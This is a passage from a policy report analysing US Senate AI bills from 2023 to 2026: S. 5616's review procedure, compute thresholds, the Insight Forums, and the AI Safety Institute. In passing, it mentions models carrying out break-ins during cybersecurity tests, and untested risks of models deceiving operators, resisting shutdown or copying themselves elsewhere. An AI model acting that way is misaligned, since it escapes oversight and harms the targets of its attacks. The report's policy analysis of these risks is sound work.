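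The group asked for comments by 17 May. One reply, MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), asked the senators to cover loss of control as well as misuse. In June, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), Romney complained that there had been "no regulatory action taken yet" in the United States against such dangers.

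### From licence to review

Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616; U.S. Congress, 2024) on 19 December 2024, fifteen days before the Congress ended. Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, joined the original four senators. She and Romney had led the Homeland Security subcommittee that held a hearing on AI and national security in September 2023. The bill's findings cite testimony from that hearing that the government might lack the powers it needed.

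In the bill, the sponsors chose the Commerce Department as the regulator, added radiological weapons to the list of risks, and set deadlines and penalties. They also weakened the main safeguard. The framework required a developer to get a licence before release, while the bill required it to test the model and notify the government, which could then review the model and forbid its release. If the regulator failed to act because it was short-staffed or undecided, the developer could release the model under the bill, whereas the framework would have made it wait for a licence.

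The bill omits two other parts of the framework. It has no tiers and does not expressly allow the government to approve a release on conditions. It also does not expressly require developers to notify anyone before training begins. But developers would have to report on the safeguards they used during training, so officials would probably hear about most large training runs anyway.

Senator Maggie Hassan's office compared the new reviews to those of CFIUS in its announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. But CFIUS has stronger powers than the bill provides. It can negotiate conditions with a buyer and investigate an unreported deal, even after it has closed. The president can then order the buyer to sell.

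### The Commerce office and its standards

The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within 180 days. Its head would be an under secretary of commerce, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The under secretary would need experience in national security, but not in AI. Eight federal bodies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services, would each lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. The under secretary could also hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules and pay scales, which would help because AI companies pay specialists far more than the government does.

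The bill authorises $50 million for the office without specifying a period. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law.

Within a year, the office would issue rules requiring cloud companies and sellers of chips in certain export-control categories to check their foreign customers. The companies would record each customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, note where the customer would use the product, and report any transaction that might threaten national security.

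The framework had aimed these checks at large amounts of hardware, but the bill sets no minimum. A cloud company renting a small web server to a bakery in Toronto would have to collect the same information as one renting out ten thousand AI chips. The bill also treats any company organised under American law as a US person. A foreign military could therefore set up a company in Delaware and rent chips through it, and these rules would not require the cloud provider to find out who owned the company.

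Developers would have to follow standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. These standards could address only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and would apply during training, including when the developer chose its training data. For example, a developer might have to remove papers on making viruses more infectious. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would set security standards for model weights, though the bill gives it no deadline.

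The later state laws in California and New York put duties only on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Romney group also proposed to cover the companies that supply developers, as California's unsuccessful S.B. 1047 did. Covering suppliers makes a law harder to evade, because a company that hides a training run from the government still has to get its chips or computing time from a supplier.

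### A model's path from training to release

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sell access to it in the United States. The company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start the training run. From then on, it must follow the red-teaming and security standards and report to the office on how it does so.

Once the model is ready, the company runs an evaluation that the office has designed, which the sponsors called a "take-home test". The company sends the office its results and written notice that it wants to deploy the model. The under secretary can then choose whether to open a review. Reviewers grade the results against a standard rubric and decide whether the company has done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous outputs.

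The office would therefore be relying on tests that the company had run itself. A company in a hurry might use weak prompts or too few attempts and honestly report that the model did nothing dangerous. The under secretary can demand "additional materials", which might include access to the model so that government experts could repeat the test. But the bill does not mention such access or require the government to test anything.

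The office must complete its review within 90 days of accepting the company's notice and report the result within five more days. The under secretary may prohibit deployment if the review finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and must explain why. The company can then submit new material and request another review, which the office must finish within 90 days of the request. The company can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

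A company that lost the first review, immediately requested a second, lost again and then appealed could wait 280 days for an answer (90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90), plus any time it spent fixing the model. If it appealed straight after the first review, it would wait at most 185 days. Notice within five days is one of the two conditions for a prohibition, so the office might lose the power to block the model if it sent its letter on the sixth day.

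Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. For other violations, the under secretary would have to impose a fine of up to $1 million a day, with no minimum. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the law. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill made $1 million a day the minimum fine instead.

Under the bill, executives would face prison if their company gave notice of a model, lost the review and released the model anyway. They would not face prison if the company released the model without telling the office, because there would be no prohibition to violate. Only a review can lead to a prohibition, and a first review can begin only after the company has given notice. The company would still risk a court order and fines of up to $365 million a year.

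### The time to reach 10²⁶ operations

The bill also requires the owners of large data centres to report each one's location and owner. A covered data centre has a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at that speed, it would reach the threshold for a covered model in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No real training run reaches the theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the same data centre would need about 29 days.

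The two thresholds therefore fit together fairly well, since a covered data centre can train a covered model in about a month. But one with half the capacity could do so in about 58 days at 40 per cent, which is still a practical length for a training run, and its owner would not have to report anything. The bill also counts only machines in one place, so a company could split a training run between two sites that each fell below the threshold.

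Data centres have grown a great deal since 2024. An NVIDIA H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the bill's threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 18.5 hours at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about two days at 40 per cent of that speed.

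Those conversions depend on numerical precision, which the bill does not specify. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A data centre with 60,000 H100s would therefore be above the threshold at 8-bit precision but below it at 16-bit.

The sponsors also seem to have garbled a phrase from the executive order. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order covered clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. Fast networking matters because thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly. The bill covers machines with the required capacity, "including those connected" by such a network, so fast networking is an example rather than a condition. The owner of a data centre that only ran finished models could reasonably be unsure whether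 to report it.

### Release during a review

The bill forbids a company to deploy a model that the office has prohibited, but it does not expressly forbid deployment during a review. A company could therefore release its model the day after giving notice, when the office would still have most of its 90 days left to review it.

FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* interpreted the 90 days as time developers would have to give the office. The sponsors probably intended that, since the bill calls the procedure a "pre-deployment review". The under secretary could try to add a waiting period by regulation, but a company could argue in court that Congress had set a deadline for the office and none for developers. A prohibition issued after deployment could still work for a model the company hosted, but not for one whose weights it had published. The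 sponsors could have prevented this by adding one sentence forbidding deployment until the office had finished its review or declined to open one.

The bill is also weak against dangers discovered after release. The office must finish a first review within 90 days of accepting the notice and cannot prohibit anything without a review. If a researcher found six months later that the model could help someone make a nerve agent, the office would have no clear power to withdraw it. Dario Amodei had told the July 2023 hearing to expect roughly this.

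Hassan's office said that the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". The text contains no such presumption, but its procedure has much the same effect. A model is blocked only if the under secretary chooses to open a review, determines that the risks are insufficiently mitigated, and then chooses to prohibit the model, so a model goes on sale when the evidence is unclear. Bengio and colleagues had instead recommended requiring the developer to show that its model was safe.

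### Models without American users

A covered model must be "accessible to users in the United States". The sponsors presumably wanted to cover foreign models only if Americans could use them. But an unreleased model is not accessible to the public, so on a literal reading it is not covered. The security standards and the pre-deployment review would then apply only after deployment, too late for the review to serve its purpose.

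A court would probably reject that reading, because the bill treats a company as a covered developer from the time it prepares a training run. A court would have more trouble with an American company that trained a powerful model and offered it only to customers abroad. That model would meet the computing threshold and could help a foreign government build weapons, yet the bill would seem not to cover it, even though the bill is about national security. The sponsors could have covered any model trained or offered in the United States.

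Purely internal use is a larger gap, which the sponsors may have left on purpose. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could train a model, use it for years to write software or do research, and never face a review. The company might still have to follow the red-teaming and security standards if its own employees count as users. Those standards would reduce the risk of theft, but they would not let the government stop the company from using the model internally.

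The narrow definition of deployment is defensible if the main danger is that terrorists will use the model, since they would normally be outside the company, but it is harder to defend if a model can do damage on its own. For example, a ban on release would not have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, because the break-ins did not depend on outsiders having access to the models.

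The bill also bars the office from requiring tests for risks other than CBRN and cyber. The office could not make a developer check whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown. It might be able to require a test of whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, by treating this as a cyber risk. For all other risks, the bill provides only a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", due within three years and every two years after that. The limit reassured companies that the office would not expand into bias or misinformation, but the sponsors could have added loss of control to the list without adding either of those.

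### Baseline risk

The office must evaluate whether a model increases CBRN and cyber risks above a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered model. The comparison is sensible because a model adds little danger by repeating information that anyone can find in a textbook.

Researchers can measure the increase by giving a model to one group of people and withholding it from another. The Active Site trial of 153 novices did this in mid-2025 and found no meaningful increase over what people could do with the internet alone.

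But a trial of that size cannot detect a small change in a rare ability. A model that raised the share of people who could make a weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 would triple the number of potential attackers. Researchers would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No developer is likely to run such a trial before every release, so the office would have to rely mostly on tests of the model alone and on expert judgement about how much its answers would help.

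Whether a model passes could also depend on what kind of user the office has in mind, a choice the bill leaves to the under secretary. A detailed laboratory protocol might be useless to a beginner, very helpful to a biology graduate and already familiar to a virologist.

The bill compares a covered model's risk with what a person could do without any covered model but with every model below the threshold. As those models improve, the baseline rises, and a covered model can seem to add less risk even as attacks become easier overall. There is some logic in this, since blocking one model achieves little when people can get the same help elsewhere. But under the bill, a developer could not defend its model by pointing out that a rival's covered model, already on sale, gave the same help.

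Another difficulty, shown by cyber evaluations in 2026, is that the model may carry out the attack itself. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are good evidence of what the models could do, but they do not show how a person without a model would have fared against the same targets. A model would enormously increase what somebody who cannot hack could do, while a professional hacker might have got in anyway and would only have saved time. If the office chose the professional as its baseline and counted only whether an attack succeeded, it could conclude that the model made little difference, even though the model would let that professional attack many more companies at once. A useful baseline for cyber risk would have to include the time and cost of an attack.

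### How many models exceed the threshold

No known model exceeded 10²⁶ operations when Romney introduced the bill. The first to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released two months later, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch's mid-2025 list of models has only two with estimates above 10²⁶, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch labels the Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The list has 33 models above 10²⁵, so a threshold ten times lower would have covered many more.

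No reliable public count exists of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as of December 2026, because companies usually keep their training compute secret. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Newer evidence suggests that 30 may be too high. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. A reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos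 and Fable, might still be above the threshold.

A total between 10 and 30 would fit this evidence, but that is a guess. The Commerce office would have had to start with a similar guess under the bill, because developers would decide for themselves whether their models were covered, and the bill does not expressly require them to report their training compute.

### Compute thresholds in law

Other governments have put training compute into law, with different numbers and different consequences.

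| Law or proposal | Training compute | Consequence | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk"; developers must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later training | Transparency and incident reports; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | In force |
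| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Enacted |
| S. 5616 | 10²⁶ | The government may review a model and prohibit its release | Lapsed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Compulsory participation in federal tests | In committee |

The Romney group's bill has no revenue test to exempt small companies. It counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, so a five-person start-up that adapted a published model for lawyers might have to run the government's evaluation before selling it. The bill also does not explain whether an updated model needs a new notice. California's law does have a revenue test, which spares small companies from most of the law even if they train a large model (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York first took a different approach but amended its law in March 2026 to match California's, according to IAPP's *The new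 frontier*.

The usual argument for a threshold of 10²⁶ is that it exempts almost everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can afford such training runs, and that each carries out only one or two a year. The paper assumes that governments will raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, more than 200 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2030 on Epoch's projection, with about 57 new ones a year between 2027 and 2030. If the Commerce office spent 90 days reviewing each new model, it would have about 14 reviews under way at any time.

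*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. Anthropic, by contrast, wants the American threshold lowered. It called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, because much recent progress had come from better algorithms. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible, though a large company can also afford compliance more easily than a small one.

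Grok 4, released in 2025, supports his doubts about compute. Its training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any known run in Epoch AI's summary of its research. Yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

A developer can also use more computing power after training, by letting a model reason for longer or attempt a task many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that with enough computing after training, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴. Such a model would be expensive to run, which limits mass misuse but would not deter a government. S. 5616, the European law and the 2023 order count only the computing power used in training.

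Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ and adding a revenue test like California's would cover more of the efficient models without burdening small companies. But it would also multiply the office's work, and some capable models would still fall below the threshold. Testing what a model can do is a better way to judge its danger, and the threshold would then only determine which models to test first. S. 5616 used compute in roughly this way, but models below its threshold would never be tested.

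The sponsors expected the compute threshold to become outdated. Every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to Congress based on what models could do, but the changes would take effect only if Congress passed a new law. California requires a state agency to assess its definition every year, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so it could grow 25-fold between the Secretary's recommendations.

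### After the bill lapsed

S. 5616 went to the Commerce Committee and lapsed on 3 January 2025. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. Romney had not run for re-election and left the Senate that day. His four co-sponsors remained, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill by early December 2026.

The bill would now need updating. It lets the AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, give developers technical advice, but the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. A House draft from June 2026 would establish the centre in law, have it lead work on standards, and override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

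The Senate talks of September 2026 came closer to what Romney's group had wanted. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would apply only to the most capable models and let the government block unsafe ones. Cruz, who chairs the committee where S. 5616 had lapsed, said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, Stan reported. A company could challenge a block in federal court, whereas S. 5616 allowed appeals only to the Secretary of Commerce. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to test and verify their models with government experts, which would go further than the take-home test of 2024.

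## The lighter measures that Senate leaders and the White House pursued

Senate Majority Leader Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, moved more slowly than Blumenthal and Hawley. In June 2023 he said ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and promised a series of private meetings. Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich joined him as hosts. Schumer wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*.

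### The Insight Forums

The hosts held nine AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The first, a day after Blumenthal and Hawley's September hearing, drew far more senators than the hearing had. More than 65 came to hear 22 guests, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and several union and civil rights leaders, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). The hosts kept reporters out and did not let senators ask questions. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reported that Hawley wanted the chief executives to testify in open hearings and that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for an end to "special treatment" of big technology companies. Maria Cantwell said the forum was speeding up the Commerce Committee's work.

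The critics had a point. In May, Jon Ossoff had pressed Altman until he named specific capabilities that a law should cover, and the exchange is in the public transcript. At the forum, Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. Someone who wanted a licensing agency and someone who wanted labels on fake pictures could both agree to that. The guests disagreed once they discussed how to regulate, with some wanting a new agency and others preferring existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

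The forums brought in many more people than the Judiciary hearings, which heard three witnesses at a time. Over 150 experts discussed subjects from elections to copyright. About 60 per cent of the guests at the first forum came from technology companies, but later forums were more mixed. Of the 127 people who attended the first seven, 13 came from unions.

The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered "doomsday scenarios". Its 17 guests included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Schumer gave each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence ends in catastrophe, and a "p(hope)". Bourgon's p(doom) was in double digits. He told Miller that whether the odds were a coin flip or Russian roulette, they were unacceptably high. Hodan Omaar of the Information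 Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the danger in the same range as other unproven risks, such as physicists making a black hole with a particle accelerator. Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, argued that discrimination and disinformation might grow into much larger dangers if nobody dealt with them first.

A number of guests answered zero. Russell said they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. That is a reason to examine their arguments closely, but it does not refute them, and people who work full-time on preventing extinction also have a stake in their answer. Russell's better objection was that the probability depends on what governments decide to do, so asking for a forecast misses the point. Besides the hosts, only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attended any of this discussion.

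The ninth forum, later that day, was about national security, and most of its guests came from technology and defence companies. Many of them asked the government to spend more on military AI. Afterwards Rounds said it was time for the committees "to actually step in".

### The roadmap of May 2024

The four hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024, almost a year after the first Judiciary hearing and a month after Mitt Romney's group sent them its framework. Their report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, ran to 31 pages, according to Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. Before its release, Schumer said he wanted targeted bills on specific issues rather than one comprehensive plan, FedScoop reported.

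The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024) is mostly a list of requests to committees. The senators asked them to write a strong federal privacy law, protect children from AI products, consider banning social scoring, and prepare for workers losing their jobs. Many of the requests are only to "consider" or "explore" something. On liability, for example, the senators asked committees to consider whether AI companies needed additional standards.

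The senators were more definite about money, calling for federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a level a national commission on AI had recommended. They also suggested emergency funding until the regular budget reached that level. The money would pay for basic research, computing for academics, and testing at NIST, among other things. By comparison, the Romney group's bill authorised $50 million for the office that would review frontier models.

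The senators encouraged companies developing frontier models to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed "industry standards". The industry would presumably write those standards. The senators favoured rules based on what a model can do, with "proxy metrics" where tests could not measure that directly. Training compute is the obvious example. They took no position on compulsory testing before release, but asked committees to develop "an analytical framework" for deciding when it would be warranted. They also wanted committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate its likelihood and the size of the risk, and only then develop a policy.

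One idea in the national security chapter went further than either licensing proposal. The senators asked committees to develop a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does information about nuclear weapons. A company could not sell a classified model to the public under any licence. Here too, the senators left the decision to others.

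Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, counted over 80 recommendations in the roadmap and said many matched the Chamber's own. But some advocacy groups complained that the roadmap deferred regulation.

### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, had started drafting a bill before the first forum. According to Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023), his office thought companies should certify their own systems because a licensing agency would create bottlenecks. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who had asked the Judiciary Committee to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, praised the draft.

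Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 15 November 2023 with six co-sponsors, three from each party. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) sorts AI by what people use it for and has no compute threshold. In the version that the Commerce Committee approved, the main duties were these:

| Type of system | Use | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | Producing content that users see on an online platform | The platform tells its users |
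| High-impact | Deciding who gets housing, work, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance | A transparency report to the Commerce Department before deployment and every year |
| Critical-impact | Identifying people biometrically without consent, running critical infrastructure, or criminal justice | A risk assessment at least 30 days before deployment, and later self-certification |

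A system falls into the high-impact or critical-impact category only if its use also poses a significant risk to safety or violates people's rights. The duties fall mainly on the "deployer", the organisation that puts the system to use. A bank that let a GPT-4-class model decide who gets a loan would have to file the transparency report, and the model's developer would have to give the bank information about training data, known risks and recommended safeguards. An electricity company that used the same model to help run a power grid would have to carry out the risk assessment. The bill would therefore regulate many ordinary businesses, but a member of the public asking the model for help making a pathogen would fit neither category, even though this was the kind of danger that most concerned Romney's group.

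Self-certification would have taken effect slowly. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write a three-year plan, with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, unions and consumer groups. It could issue testing standards only after that, and the standards normally could not take effect for another 180 days. Deployers of critical-impact systems would then certify that they met the standards. They could not submit a certificate that they would have known was false if they had taken reasonable care.

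The department would also have learned of some dangers late. A deployer had to finish its risk assessment 30 days before launch but then had 90 days to submit a report, so the report could arrive 60 days after launch. The bill forbade the department to keep a system off the market because of what the report contained. The department could ban a deployment only to punish a company for intentionally breaking the law. The maximum fine for other violations was $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever was greater.

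The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, according to its *Executive Session* (2024), by a voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. The committee had replaced the entire text, and one change narrowed the rule on generative AI. The rule had covered nearly any public website except those of small companies, and now covered only sites that mainly host users' own content. Under the new version, a social network would have had to tell its users about AI-generated content, but OpenAI would not have had to put a notice on ChatGPT.

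In his office's announcement, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), Thune said the bill would set "basic rules of the road" and limit government intervention. Cantwell formally reported the bill to the full Senate on 18 December, 20 weeks after the committee vote and 16 days before the Congress ended. It lapsed without a floor vote.

### Voluntary commitments and an executive order

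The White House could act faster than Congress but had weaker tools. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made public promises to President Biden. They said they would have people inside and outside their companies test new models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released. Eight more companies signed in September, as Miller noted.

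No law required the companies to keep these promises. The Federal Trade Commission can punish businesses that deceive consumers, so it might have acted against a company that openly broke one. But the companies had not said how thorough their tests would be or what result would stop a release, which made a breach hard to prove.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created legal duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. Any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights and what its red-team tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, Biden set the threshold at 10²³, a thousandth of what Romney's group proposed for bioengineering models six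 months later.

The order gave the government information but did not let it block a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required the reports every quarter, but did not finish it before Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and a month before the release of Grok-3. No known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations reached the public while the order was in force, though the government may have received reports on such models because the order also covered planned training.

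### The AI Safety Institute and the bill to put it into law

In early November 2023, the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that would develop tests for advanced models. The institute had no power to demand access to a model, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release. That autumn, it and its British counterpart tested models from both companies.

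No statute required the institute to exist, so a new administration could close or change it. Cantwell and Young introduced a bill to fix this on 18 April 2024, two days after Romney's group published its framework. The bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), lists Schumer and Rounds among its co-sponsors.

The bill would have required NIST to set up the institute within 90 days to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices". NIST and the Energy Department would also have run a seven-year testing programme, giving priority to CBRN and cyber risks. Submitting models would have been voluntary for developers. The version Congress printed in December 2024 states that the bill gives NIST's director no new enforcement powers.

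Under the bill's strict confidentiality rule, only the company and the institute could see material that the company voluntarily shared and called confidential. Read literally, the rule would have stopped the institute from giving the FBI confidential test results showing that a company's model could help someone make a nerve agent. The sponsors presumably wanted companies to feel safe about sharing, since sharing was optional, but an exception for serious threats would have done little to discourage it.

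OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill in the week of its July markup, according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*. Ted Cruz was the main obstacle. The committee had dropped the bill from a scheduled markup in May, and Cruz filed dozens of amendments before the July one. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that one amendment would have replaced the whole bill. That amendment included a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order and would have required Congress to approve any major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

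The committee did not accept the moratorium but added a ban Cruz wanted on certain federal policies about race and sex. The president would have had seven days after the bill became law to forbid agencies from even recommending that developers check their systems for unequal effects on different groups. This would have been awkward for Democrats who saw bias as one of AI's main harms. The committee then approved the bill by voice vote on the same day as Thune's.

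The law firm DLA Piper expected very little floor time before the November elections and suggested that parts of the bills might go into the annual defence bill (*Major AI legislation advances in Senate*, 2024). The defence bill did not include a statutory basis for the institute. The House also had its own proposal, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the Future of Life Institute (2024) compared with the Senate's, so the two chambers would have had to agree on a text. Cantwell reported her bill on 18 December, but both it and Thune's bill lapsed.

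The institute then changed in ways the bill might have prevented. Its director left in February 2025, and the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name that June. By November 2026 the department's testing body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same organisation under a third name. White House officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to them, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

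The Cantwell–Young bill would have written the institute's name and its place within NIST into law, and the bill's confidentiality rule would have limited what the White House could see. But the bill would not have required the institute to publish its evaluations or guaranteed it good leadership.

### Whether the gradual course postponed binding rules

The best argument for starting small is that a regulator needs reliable tests before it can judge a model, as Dario Amodei warned at the July 2023 hearing. An institute that spent several years testing models voluntarily would have learned which tests worked, and Congress could then have made them compulsory. Narrow bills can also pass. The Commerce Committee approved the Take It Down Act on the same day as the two broader AI bills. The act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and Congress enacted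 it in 2025 after its sponsors reintroduced it.

Critics said this approach delayed binding rules while the technology advanced. Schumer's group took eight months after its first forum to produce a roadmap, which asked committees to consider when testing should be compulsory, a question Judiciary witnesses had been debating for a year. Relying on voluntary measures also carried a foreseeable risk, because a company can withdraw from an agreement and a president can revoke an order in a day.

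The charge of delay is only partly fair. Schumer did not hold up a finished bill on licensing or review, because neither group of senators introduced one before December 2024. Thune and Klobuchar's bill was binding and carried fines, although it regulated the wrong things to address catastrophic risk. The gradual approach did worse against its own goal of producing modest laws that both parties could accept. Congress did not even pass the bill to make a voluntary testing institute permanent.

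Thune and Klobuchar later wanted something stronger than their 2023 bill. That bill would have expressly barred the Commerce Department from blocking a system because of its risk assessment, but the one they were negotiating in September 2026 would let the government block unsafe models.

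## What AI safety advocates did

In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to create a power to block unsafe models, more than two years before John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating over one. The institute was one of several groups of safety advocates, people who press for policy against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This timing does not show that the institute persuaded the senators who later came to support the idea.

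The evidence shows that senators and their staff often listened to AI safety advocates about the proposals of 2023 and 2024, and that senators proposed a fair amount of what the advocates wanted, though they may have done so for their own reasons. There is little evidence that advocates influenced the proposals by getting a senator to do something he would not otherwise have done, and much of it comes from the advocates themselves. A convincing case would be a request that an advocate made before senators wrote a bill, that was missing from their earlier outline and from other obvious sources, and that then appeared in the text.

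### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the first Judiciary hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had earlier avoided the word "extinction" when Blumenthal asked about his worst fear.

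The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on AI risk did not ask for any law, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did, though none of them had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March, which called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Senators did begin to talk differently. In May, Blumenthal's opening list of dangers had included voice cloning and lost jobs. In July he told the witnesses that they had given "objective, fact-based views" of dangers that included "potentially even human extinction", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). He added that many other experts had mentioned the same threat, and he may well have been referring to the statement. But he had also just read written testimony from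 Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, and he had already quoted an old warning of Altman's in May. The statement probably made extinction more respectable for a senator to raise. It had no visible effect on the text of the proposals, since neither the Blumenthal–Hawley framework nor the Romney group's bill mentions extinction.

### Written comments on the Romney framework

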